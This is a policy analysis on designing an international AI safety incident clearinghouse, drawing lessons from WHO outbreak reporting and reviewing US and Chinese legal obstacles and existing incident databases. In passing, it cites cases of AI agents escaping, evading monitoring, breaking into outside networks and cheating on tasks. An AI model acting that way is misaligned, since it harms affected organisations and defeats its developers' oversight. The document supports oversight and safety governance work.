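The amendments add a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than the existing international emergency, and require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules. Two new articles set up a financing mechanism and a committee of states to support implementation (English text in the Dutch government gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen). The 24-hour duty remains, and WHO still has no right to inspect an outbreak without permission.

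Amendments to the International Health Regulations bind every party that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected these on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. It had helped start the reform and had endorsed the outcome a year earlier, before a change of president. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), from the American health department (HHS), claims that the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns. That is wrong, because governments may ignore WHO's recommendations under the regulations. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, calls the rejection misguided and reports that a few other countries also opted out, mostly to assert their sovereignty.

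### SARS, 2002 to 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) was a new disease that began in Guangdong, in southern China. At the time, the regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no international duty to report it. Chinese secrecy rules also treated infectious disease outbreaks as state secrets until the health authorities announced them.

| Date | Doctors in China | Chinese authorities | WHO |
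|---|---|---|---|
| November 2002 to January 2003 | See unexplained pneumonia that also infects hospital staff | Provincial experts investigate and warn hospitals, but not the public | Has only rumours of bad flu |
| 10–11 February | | Guangdong announces 305 cases and 5 deaths | Receives an email claiming more than 100 deaths in a week, and asks Beijing about it |
| 21 February | An infected doctor from Guangdong checks into a Hong Kong hotel | | |
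| 12–15 March | | | Issues a global alert, then names the disease and warns travellers |
| 26 March | | Raise Guangdong's count to 792 cases by the end of February | |
| Early April | Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, tells the press that one Beijing hospital has about 60 cases | The health minister reports 12 cases in all of Beijing | Sends a team to Guangdong after waiting for permission |
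| 20 April | | Raise Beijing's count from 37 to 339, and remove the health minister and the city's mayor | |

The email of 10 February greatly exaggerated the number of deaths but correctly reported a dangerous outbreak in Guangdong. An unofficial report can be worth following up even if its figures are wrong. Beijing replied that the outbreak was coming under control, and WHO issued its alert only a month later, after hospital staff in Hanoi and Hong Kong had fallen ill.

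SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed 774. Countries that reported their cases openly could still suffer economic damage. In April 2003, WHO advised travellers to avoid Toronto, although Canada had been reporting its cases.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

By December 2019 China had an international duty to report outbreaks and an online system, built after SARS, that let hospitals alert national officials directly. Doctors in Wuhan noticed the new disease quickly, but the warning slowed down after that.

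| Date | Doctors and scientists in China | Chinese authorities | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27–30 December | A Wuhan doctor reports unusual pneumonia, a commercial laboratory finds signs of a new coronavirus, and the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang warns colleagues | Wuhan's health commission tells hospitals to report cases but not to release information | |
| 31 December | | Wuhan announces 27 cases and no clear spread between people | Finds the announcement online |
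| 1–3 January | Police reprimand Li for spreading rumours | Give WHO details of 44 patients on 3 January | Asks China on 1 January to verify the reports |
| 5 January | A team in Shanghai has the virus's genetic sequence | | Publishes its first bulletin |
| 9–12 January | The Shanghai team's sequence appears online on 11 January, without official permission | Confirm a new coronavirus, report the first death and release sequences on 12 January | Publishes guidance for countries |
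| 14 January | | The head of the health commission privately calls it the worst challenge since SARS | Repeats that China has found no clear spread between people, though one official says limited spread is possible |
| 20–23 January | | Confirm spread between people and lock down Wuhan | An expert committee splits over declaring an emergency |
| 30 January | | | Declares an international emergency |

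The Associated Press used leaked documents to reveal the private assessment of 14 January. It also reported that Chinese government laboratories had the sequence for more than a week before releasing it. Without the sequence, laboratories abroad could not make a precise test for the virus. The AP also found that WHO officials complained privately about the lack of data while WHO praised China in public.

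People still dispute who first told WHO about the outbreak. WHO's early statements gave the impression that China had reported it, but in a later timeline WHO said that its own staff had found the announcement on a Wuhan website. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, says that it also warned WHO on 31 December, in an email mentioning that patients were in isolation. WHO replies that the email only asked for information.

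WHO's conduct is also disputed. *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, from the American disease-control agency CDC, accuses WHO of causing the world to lose critical weeks and of echoing China despite evidence that China had suppressed information. WHO (2026) answers that it asked China for information immediately and had alerted the world by 11 January, when China reported the first death. Both accounts can be partly right, because WHO told other countries early about the outbreak but also passed on China's reassurance about how the virus spread.

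The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, reviewed these weeks in 2021. It credited doctors in Wuhan with spotting the outbreak, but found that Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully in January. It thought WHO could have declared an emergency a week earlier, and that the regulations held WHO back more than they helped. It also found that most other countries wasted February, after WHO had raised the alarm. A faster warning from China might have saved many lives, although some governments would have ignored it too.

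The panel recommended letting WHO publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. The 2024 amendments grant neither power.

### Listening to people who are not members

In both outbreaks, people without authority to speak for China knew more than WHO did. The same problem can occur within an AI developer. At OpenAI, what one team saw in May did not reach the leaders who restarted the tests in July. A clearinghouse that accepted only formal reports from companies would not have learned what the team saw.

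The intermediary could instead collect signs of danger from other sources, such as victims, independent researchers, the makers of shared software and perhaps developers' own employees. Staff would tell the developer what they had found and give it a day to respond. If it did not answer, they could warn members about the danger and describe the evidence as unverified.

This need not break the promise of anonymity, which would cover only what a developer reports. Staff could still use what they learned elsewhere. Developers would then have a reason to report first, since if they waited, someone else might describe the incident and name the company. But members might suspect staff of passing off a confidential report as a rumour, so staff would have to record where each piece of information came from and let an auditor check the record.

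Unofficial sources could persuade a government to report an outbreak by making it harder to hide. Suppose the government loses 10 if it reports promptly, 25 if the news comes out late, and nothing if nobody finds out. On average, it loses less by reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 10/25, or 40%. If unofficial sources raise that chance from 30% to 60%, the expected loss from silence rises from 7.5 to 15, which is more than the 10 it would lose by reporting.

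For AI, unofficial sources would help most with break-ins, because the victim is outside the company and may have records. They would be of little help with capability warnings, because a model that has never left the laboratory leaves no evidence outside it.

### The price of reporting first

Rewards can also change the comparison. If a country that reports promptly receives help worth 4, its net loss falls to 6, and reporting is the better choice when the chance of discovery is above 24%.

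Governments have often punished countries that report outbreaks early. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus and told the world within days. The United States, Britain and the European Union quickly restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already elsewhere. South Africa complained that it was being punished for having good laboratories. The International Health Regulations call for countries to justify such restrictions to WHO, but nobody compensates the affected country for its losses.

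A Chinese developer has the same worry when it considers telling American rivals that its agents escaped. The clearinghouse cannot stop Washington from adding restrictions, but it could get both governments to promise in advance not to use a report as grounds for new ones. It could also offer its own help, such as engineers to assist with the repair.

### Indonesia's virus samples

Outbreak experts share virus samples as well as information. Companies need samples of the flu virus to make vaccines, and countries have long sent these samples free of charge to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates.

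Early in 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more people there than in any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company had used an Indonesian sample to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. She argued that a country owns the viruses found in its territory. Critics replied that withholding them endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because scientists could not tell whether the virus was becoming able to spread between people. The International Health Regulations did not clearly settle the matter. Under them, countries are supposed to make it easier to transport samples but are not explicitly obliged to share viruses.

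WHO's members reached a compromise in 2011, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries send the network's laboratories samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. A vaccine maker that wants the samples must sign a contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced or reserving 10% for sale at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also contribute to its costs every year.

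The framework gives countries a reason to share before anyone knows which of them will need the vaccine. Its main limitation is that it covers only pandemic flu. No flu pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver the vaccine while their own governments were demanding it.

Chinese developers could raise Supari's objection to an AI clearinghouse. They might report a weakness and then see an American company use the report to improve defensive tools that it refuses to sell in China. The concern is realistic, because Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to Mythos included no Chinese institution. The clearinghouse could require any member that builds a repair or a test from a report to share the result with all the others, but it would be harder to demand access to the model that found the repair.

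### Sharing sequences under conditions

The flu contracts work because companies need physical samples, and the laboratories that supply them can require a signature first. Scientists can now do much of the same work with a virus's genetic sequence, which anyone can copy without signing anything. AI safety findings can be copied in the same way.

GISAID, a database of virus sequences that opened in 2008, requires users to register under their own names, credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them, and not share the data with unregistered people. These terms reassured scientists who feared that better-equipped rivals would publish first. Laboratories, including Chinese ones, have shared millions of COVID-19 virus sequences through GISAID.

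But the database depends heavily on its founder, Peter Bogner, and outsiders have struggled to find out who makes its decisions. In 2023 the journal *Science* reported that researchers had lost access after disputes, and published evidence that Bogner had used an invented identity. That year GISAID also temporarily suspended scientists who had analysed Chinese data from the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. It said they had broken its terms, which they denied.

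Conditions on access can therefore persuade rivals to share information, but whoever enforces the conditions gains power over those rivals. An AI clearinghouse would need to publish its reasons for suspending a member and let someone other than its director hear appeals.

### An agreement that nobody can sign yet

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2025), by the American health policy organisation KFF, reports that 124 countries voted for it and 11 abstained, including Russia and Iran. The United States did not take part in the vote.

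The agreement would extend the bargain over flu samples to other dangerous pathogens, but its members left the details to an annex on access and benefits. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) says that countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex. They missed their first target, the WHO assembly of May 2026. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more sessions will follow in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

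One dispute is over whether people should be able to download sequences without identifying themselves. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want to allow this. Developing countries object that nobody can make a user share any resulting vaccine if nobody knows who used the sequence. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September, negotiators were also still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part.

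An AI clearinghouse could hide who sent a report, but it should record everyone who receives it. Without that record, it could not require members to share what they built from the report, or limit the detailed findings to members that contribute. Its founders should also agree on how to share benefits before the clearinghouse opens. WHO's members postponed that question to reach an agreement, and it has held up everything else for 18 months.

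### After the United States left

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, and his government declared the exit complete on 22 January 2026. It stopped all payments, recalled its staff and left WHO's committees, according to HHS's *Fact Sheet US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*.

It is legally unclear whether the United States has left the World Health Organization (WHO). Goodman (2026), in *Trump administration completes US' split from the World Health Organization*, reports that the country owed about $260 million in dues and that WHO cannot force it to pay. The lawyer Lawrence Gostin argues in the article that the United States cannot properly leave without paying. WHO had not confirmed the withdrawal when its members met in May. Diplomats told Hürriyet Daily News, in *WHO kicks off annual assembly amid hantavirus, Ebola crises*, that most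 members preferred to leave the question open.

American officials intend to replace WHO's warnings partly through agreements with individual countries. The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* reports that in January they admitted they had not resolved the loss of foreign data that could give early warning of a pandemic. Agreements with individual countries also leave gaps wherever the United States has no partner or is on bad terms with one.

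The CDC and WHO still have some contact. In February 2025 WHO reported that the CDC had stopped sharing seasonal flu data and talking to it about flu, according to Public Citizen, an American advocacy group. A year later, CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains to be included in fall flu* reported that CDC scientists were due to join the WHO meeting that chooses the strains for flu vaccines by video. WHO's flu surveillance draws on patients in 130 countries, according to Michigan Public's *Why it's a bit surprising that the U.S. is attending a key* (2026), and no American agency could easily replace it.

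During the hantavirus outbreak in May, WHO's director-general said information was flowing in both directions as before. The Greek newspaper Proto Thema reported that a WHO virus specialist described almost daily talks with a CDC counterpart. WHO officials also said the United States remained a party to the health regulations, though according to KFF the American government says it is no longer bound by them. Argentina, which had announced its own withdrawal, supplied 2,500 test kits for laboratories in five countries. Specialists on both sides evidently still wanted to talk, but they now do so at their governments' discretion. The outbreak was also small, and reporting it did the United States no harm.

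WHO suffered more from the loss of American funding, which had made up 15.6% of its revenue in 2022 and 2023. KFF reports that WHO cut almost 3,000 positions, or 22% of its staff, in the first half of 2025.

An AI clearinghouse would be more exposed. If it had twelve members paying equal fees, seven of them American, an order from Washington to leave would remove 58% of its income and most of its reports. Housing it in a UN agency would not prevent that. To keep its staff after members left, it could collect fees a year in advance, hold a reserve and require notice of withdrawal. It could also keep exchanging urgent warnings with former members, as WHO has done with the CDC, if their governments still allowed them to respond.

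## Legal exposure in the United States and China

A company may decline to join a clearinghouse on its lawyers' advice, even if no official has told it to stay out. No American or Chinese law appears to ban reporting to such a body outright. But laws on competition, exports, personal data, secrecy and evidence each restrict part of what a useful report would contain, and few of them were written with AI agents in mind.

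Suppose the clearinghouse is in a third country. A developer in California wants to report that its agents escaped through a flaw in shared package software. Its report includes extracts from the agents' logs and a note on the training that made them so persistent. The clearinghouse will send a de-identified version to its members, including one in Beijing.

### Joining a body with competitors

The Californian developer first has to sign an agreement with its competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, including trade with foreign countries. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts normally condemn, without considering their benefits, agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason",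 which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks that sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious concerns and would probably survive a challenge.

Several current and former officials agree, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September 2026 that legitimate safety work needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". OpenAI's policy chief likewise said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

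The legal risk is greater when a report reveals what a competitor is about to sell. Mondaq treats discussions of model capabilities and release dates as legally riskier than reports of flaws and incidents. A capability warning should therefore omit the model's release date. Removing the company's name helps less if readers can guess it. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* cites Agri Stats, which circulated data among meat producers. The Justice Department alleged that the data helped producers raise prices and cut output, and the case has since settled. Plaintiffs in private lawsuits claimed that producers could recognise one another in the anonymised reports.

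In health-care guidance that they withdrew in 2023, American agencies treated an exchange of price data between hospitals as legally safe if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and each figure drew on at least five contributors, none supplying more than a quarter of it. Those conditions would also help hide who sent a safety report, but a three-month wait would make an urgent warning useless.

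Officials' views do not stop private lawsuits. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements and does not concern safety reports. But if the clearinghouse warned of a dangerous capability and four members then postponed their releases, a plaintiff could present the warning as evidence of an agreement to slow development. Staff should therefore describe the danger and let each member decide alone whether to delay anything.

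Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case normally recover three times their loss, so $40 million of proven harm costs the defendants $120 million. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies can limit damages to the actual $40 million by registering a joint research venture. Felstead notes that such a venture may exchange and analyse research information, although the law protects only people who make or carry out a contract. Registration would reveal who belongs to the clearinghouse but not who sent a report. Moving the clearinghouse abroad would change little, since American companies would still be cooperating in a market with American customers.

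### Sending the report abroad

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology as well as goods. They define technology, roughly, as the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Emailing this information to another country is an export, and so is showing it to a foreign citizen in the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export.

Whether an American developer needs an export licence to share information depends on the content, the destination and the recipient. Much information about ordinary commercial software can go to China without one. But almost anything covered by US export regulations needs a licence if the recipient is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign organisations. The department added Zhipu, the developer now called Z.ai, in January 2025. An American company might therefore be free to warn one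 of an intermediary's Chinese members but not another.

Basing the clearinghouse in a third country does not avoid export controls. If the sender knows that a report will be forwarded to China, the regulations treat sending it as an export to China, and showing it to a Chinese citizen on the clearinghouse's staff can also count as one. Removing identifying details doesn't help either, because the rules depend on the report's technical content.

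The regulations don't cover information that anyone can obtain without restriction. The Californian developer could therefore put its whole account on a public blog, where attackers and listed companies could read it, but might need a licence to send the same account confidentially to twelve developers. The regulations also let researchers send unpublished manuscripts to foreign reviewers. A clearinghouse that published every report after an embargo might claim similar treatment, but it isn't a journal, and a cautious company would ask the Commerce Department first.

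The controls on hacking tools have a more useful exception. Since 2022 they have not applied to technology exchanged with those responsible for organising a repair, if the purpose is to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. A clearinghouse that coordinated repairs would have a good argument that it qualified. But the exception lifts only these controls, so a company on the Entity List would probably still be off limits.

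The agents' logs raise a separate problem because they may contain copies of files the agents opened. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 bars or restricts commercial transactions that give China, or companies there, access to large amounts of sensitive personal data about Americans. The threshold is 10,000 people for health data and 1,000 for biometric data such as fingerprints. The rule applies even to anonymised or encrypted data, so deleting patients' names would not be enough. It also requires Americans who sell such data to other foreigners to forbid resale to China. Lawyers could argue about whether a free exchange of safety reports is a commercial transaction. The developer can avoid that argument by removing the personal records before it sends the logs, since engineers don't need them to understand how the agent got in.

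The note on training may contain a trade secret. In both countries, a secret keeps its legal protection only while the owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. A confidential report to members who have signed a secrecy agreement can meet that test, but a published one can't. De-identification doesn't help here, because a training method that rivals can all read is no longer secret whoever invented it. If a member misused the secret, the sender would have to enforce the agreement abroad. The agreement could send disputes to arbitration, since China and the United States have both joined the treaty under which courts enforce foreign arbitrators' awards. (The developer must also check that it isn't passing on a supplier's secrets.)

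### The report as evidence

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents that the other side holds or controls. Someone suing over the escape could therefore demand the developer's copy of the report it sent to the intermediary. De-identifying the report wouldn't prevent this, because the plaintiff already knows who the developer is.

Basing the clearinghouse abroad makes its copy of a report harder to obtain, and immunity for its archives would make it harder still, but neither protects the developer's own copy in California. Deleting that copy when a lawsuit is likely can itself bring penalties. The developer can limit the damage by reporting facts and leaving out its lawyers' advice, because sharing confidential legal advice with outsiders usually ends the right to withhold it from a court.

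The FAA may not use American pilots' reports to NASA against them. No similar protection covers AI safety reports in general, but a US cybersecurity law covers some of them.

### The law that expires on 11 December

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to warn each other and the government about cyber threats. It shields them from antitrust liability and certain lawsuits, and exempts what they tell the government from disclosure under public-records laws, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). Companies also keep trade-secret protection and legal privilege for information they give the government, but the Act would not preserve these for information given to a private clearinghouse abroad.

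The act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The flaw in the package software clearly fits, and the route the agents took through it probably does too. The finding that training made them persistent probably doesn't, because it describes a model's behaviour rather than a threat to a computer system. A capability warning would qualify only to the extent that it described a method of attack.

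The antitrust exemption covers exchanges between private entities. The act's definition of a private entity excludes a "foreign power", which includes foreign governments and bodies they direct and control. A privately owned Chinese developer is not automatically excluded, but a plaintiff could argue that the Chinese government controls it. The clearinghouse itself might count as a foreign power if several governments ran it, which is a reason to leave control with the companies.

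A company would be rash to send a report to a listed Chinese firm on the bolder argument that the act overrides export controls as well. That argument relies on the act's wording, which allows sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law". In *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein calls similar wording critical to companies' confidence, but it was writing about litigation risks.

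Congress has also kept renewing the act for only months at a time. It let the act lapse at the end of September 2025, restored it in November, let it lapse again in January and renewed it retroactively in February. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain, with control of Congress about to change hands.

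Even a purely American clearinghouse depends on this law. The Treasury Department recently set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies find and repair vulnerabilities together. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes industry groups' warning that Gold Eagle is "fundamentally at risk" if the law's protections lapse.

### From Beijing to California

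If the developer in Beijing has the escape and wants to report it, it may have to tell its own government first. Under measures in force since November 2025, companies that run networks must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration within four hours, or to other authorities within one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. A company that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may receive leniency. It is less clear whether the rules apply when a company's AI agents break into somebody else's network while its own keeps running.

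The developer then has to decide what may leave the country. China's rule on vulnerabilities probably bars it from telling a foreign clearinghouse about an unpublished flaw in another company's software. The rest of the report falls under the Data Security Law of 2021. The Cyberspace Administration must complete a security assessment before a company sends abroad any "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. The assessment can take 45 working days, by which time the warning may be useless. Rules from 2024 help somewhat, since a company need not treat data as important unless officials have told it that the data is important or published a notice saying so. Logs that contain personal information may need separate approval, depending on how many people they cover and how sensitive the details are.

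The same law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without permission. If the clearinghouse passed the report to the FBI, Chinese officials might accuse the developer of sending it there indirectly. Staff should therefore promise not to volunteer Chinese reports to foreign police. But a Chinese company's lawyers would know that staff could not refuse a valid order from a court in the host state.

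Secrecy law is the most serious obstacle because engineers could go to prison. China's state-secrets law covers matters of science and technology as well as defence, and officials decide what is secret. Its counter-espionage law, broadened in 2023, also covers illegally giving foreign organisations documents or data related to "national security and interests", which it does not define. An engineer could fairly safely report that agents cheat on impossible tasks, but reporting that an agent had entered a ministry's network would be dangerous. Warning that a new model is good at hacking carries a risk somewhere between the two, and no lawyer could promise that the warning was safe to send.

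De-identification does not help with these laws, because the developer has already sent the original abroad by the time the clearinghouse's staff start removing details. The clearinghouse could instead open an office in China to prepare the report before it crosses the border. Chinese officials could then approve the text, but they could also demand the original and the sender's name, so a Chinese developer would have to choose between legal safety and anonymity from its own government.

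China also restricts exports of some AI technology, which companies can export only with a licence from the Commerce Ministry. This requirement is more likely to apply to a training method than to an incident report.

Once the report reaches California, reading it breaks no American export rule, but answering it might. If an American engineer writes back that the repair works only after a further change to the software, that reply is an export. Saying only whether the flaw was present discloses much less technology.

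Some Chinese companies and experts evidently want this kind of exchange. Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Huawei contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It calls for coordinated incident reporting across borders, but states that it represents no country's position, so a company could not rely on it if officials objected to a report.

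### Reporting abroad and staying silent at home

Developers increasingly have to report incidents to their own regulators or to foreign ones whose markets they serve.

| Place | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
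| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| European Union | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office |
| China | Usually 4 hours for a serious cybersecurity incident | Provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration |

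California exempts these reports from its public-records law, though officials may pass them to other parts of government. European officials must protect trade secrets in the reports they receive. These rules protect what a company tells the regulator but not what it tells a clearinghouse.

California defines an incident narrowly. Its definition mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developer to escape its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. No injuries have been reported from the break-ins of 2026. A developer could decide in good faith that a similar case did not qualify and still send it to the clearinghouse.

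A developer's report to the clearinghouse could later be used as evidence against it. Suppose the developer tells the clearinghouse on day 3 that its agents evaded monitoring, and tells California on day 20. If the incident qualified, the clearinghouse's receipt would show that the developer knew about it on day 3 and missed the state's 15-day deadline by at least two days. Officials could also get the alert through another member and then ask each Californian company whether it had sent the report. There are so few of these companies that officials could identify the developer in about a day.

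The developer can avoid most of this exposure by checking its duties at home before it writes to anyone abroad, and by giving everyone the same facts. The intermediary's staff could remind senders of the deadlines but should not ask whether they have met them, because a record of the answer could also become evidence. The order matters even more in China, where a company that told foreigners about a serious incident before telling its own government would have missed a four-hour deadline and might also look disloyal.

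A broader federal reporting duty would limit what an American developer could withhold from the U.S. government. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering anything that weakens their case that a released model is safe for national security. The agency could investigate and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects pressure for rules on advanced models next year but calls their scope and timing uncertain. If Congress adopted a scheme like Ortega's, the clearinghouse could still hide an American sender's identity from its rivals, but could seldom hide it from the U.S. government.

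### Which remedies need new law

| Remedy | What it solves | What it leaves open | Does it need new law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the finding | American export controls | Loss of trade secrets and anonymity, use by attackers, Chinese secrecy law | No |
| Antitrust review letter | Most of the risk that the Justice Department will sue | Private lawsuits, and every law outside antitrust | No |
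| Export licence or exemption | American export controls, for the recipients it names | Lawsuits, personal data, Chinese law | A licence does not; a general exemption needs a regulation |
| Statutory safe harbour | Whatever the legislature chooses to include | The other country's law | Yes |
| Relay between governments | The company's need for permission to send a report abroad | Anonymity from its own government, and delay | Probably not |

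Publishing suits general lessons but not unrepaired flaws.

The easiest way to deal with American antitrust officials is to request a review letter. A company describes its plan, and the Justice Department replies whether it currently intends to challenge it. In 2014 the department told a company called CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge a service through which members could share cyber incidents anonymously. The service was similar to a clearinghouse, though the letter did not address Chinese competitors. According to Mondaq, such guidance can persuade a court in a private lawsuit but cannot bind it. The head of the antitrust division has offered to meet with any laboratory that has a concern, so a group of developers could approach the department now.

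The Commerce Department could also exempt safety reports without Congress, much as it already lets American companies share some technology with listed firms in bodies that set technical standards. But this would be politically difficult. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties for tighter controls on chip sales to China. Officials who relaxed the rules for Chinese AI developers at the same time, even for safety reports, would be pressed to justify the decision.

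Only a statute could keep safety reports out of American lawsuits altogether, and the leading bill would not do that. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), by the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about serious AI risks, including loss of control and help with cyber weapons. It would therefore cover many of the reports a clearinghouse wants. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. Recipients would need internal controls to prevent other uses of the information.

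The bill also lists the theft or distillation of AI by "covered nations", which include China, among the risks it is meant to reduce. It does not exclude every Chinese company from an exchange, but it would let the Attorney General ask a court to stop cooperation likely to increase the overall risk. Sending details of an escape to Beijing would be an obvious target. According to Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, sponsors have added the bill to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that a separate House proposal would exclude companies headquartered in China from its AI security programme. Congress is helping American developers cooperate with each other, partly to defend themselves against Chinese ones.

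China might need less new legislation, because its laws give officials so much discretion. The Cyberspace Administration and the secrecy authorities could list the kinds of safety report that companies may send abroad, and the industry ministry could amend its rule on vulnerabilities. But officials could withdraw that permission as easily as they gave it, and could then reconsider the cases of companies that had reported under the old list.

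No company could safely send abroad, by itself, a Chinese report about an AI agent in a ministry's network, so it would suit the two governments to relay such a report. Developers could start exchanging reports about flaws in shared software sooner if they had a review letter from the US Justice Department and written answers from the US Commerce Department and the Cyberspace Administration of China.

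## Could existing incident databases and industry bodies be extended?

A new clearinghouse would need staff, money and legal permission. Developers could avoid some of the work of setting one up if a body that already collects information on AI incidents took on the job. Several such bodies exist, but the public ones have little information about what happens inside companies, and the confidential ones have no known Chinese members.

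### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, is a public collection of reports of harms involving AI systems. Anyone can submit an incident, usually by sending a news article, and editors decide whether to list it. By 2024 it held more than 2,000 reports. AIAAIC, another public repository, works similarly but also lists controversies. The OECD's incident monitor uses software to search the news and group articles about the same event.

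These databases don't need a company's cooperation, so they can include Chinese developers that would never join an American body. But they list an event only if someone outside the company notices it and a journalist writes about it. A near miss does little harm, so there is often no victim to complain. The Medicare breach did affect an outsider, but a database that relied on the news could not have listed it until 24 September 2026, 14 weeks after the agent got in.

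The OECD also tracks hazards, which it defines as events that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. That definition covers near misses, but the monitor finds only those reported in the press. Comparing American and Chinese developers using these databases would therefore partly measure how freely journalists work in each country.

A public database could start accepting confidential reports, and its editors already know how to classify incidents. It would need separate staff to handle these reports, because an editor who had read a developer's private account might unintentionally use it when writing the public entry.

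### What six American companies already share

The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to a working clearinghouse for advanced AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the non-profit in 2023, and in March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share safety information. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), six companies take part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

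The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their tests, monitoring and incident plans.

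Capability warnings and many safety findings fit this agreement well, but incident reports fit less naturally. Nobody was attacking OpenAI's models when its agents escaped, so a member would probably have to describe the escape as a matter of model autonomy. That description would cover what the agents could do, but perhaps not the outage that staff handled without knowing about the message board.

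The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their safeguards as a result, but it gives no figures. An earlier outside review, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), found the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear".

The Hugging Face break-in was a discouraging test of the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been parties to it for more than a year, yet Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's public announcement. There appears to be no public evidence of an earlier warning through the Forum. OpenAI may have had nothing to send, since its leaders had not understood what one team saw in May.

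In advice published on 12 May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary exchange suits near misses better than formal reporting to governments does. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report.

The Forum is also too small to hide a sender well. If it removed the company's name from a report, each recipient would have only five other companies to suspect, each with a 20% chance of being the sender before the recipient considered the report's contents. In the earlier example, a developer stopped gaining from reporting when that chance reached 20%.

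### The American centre that has not opened

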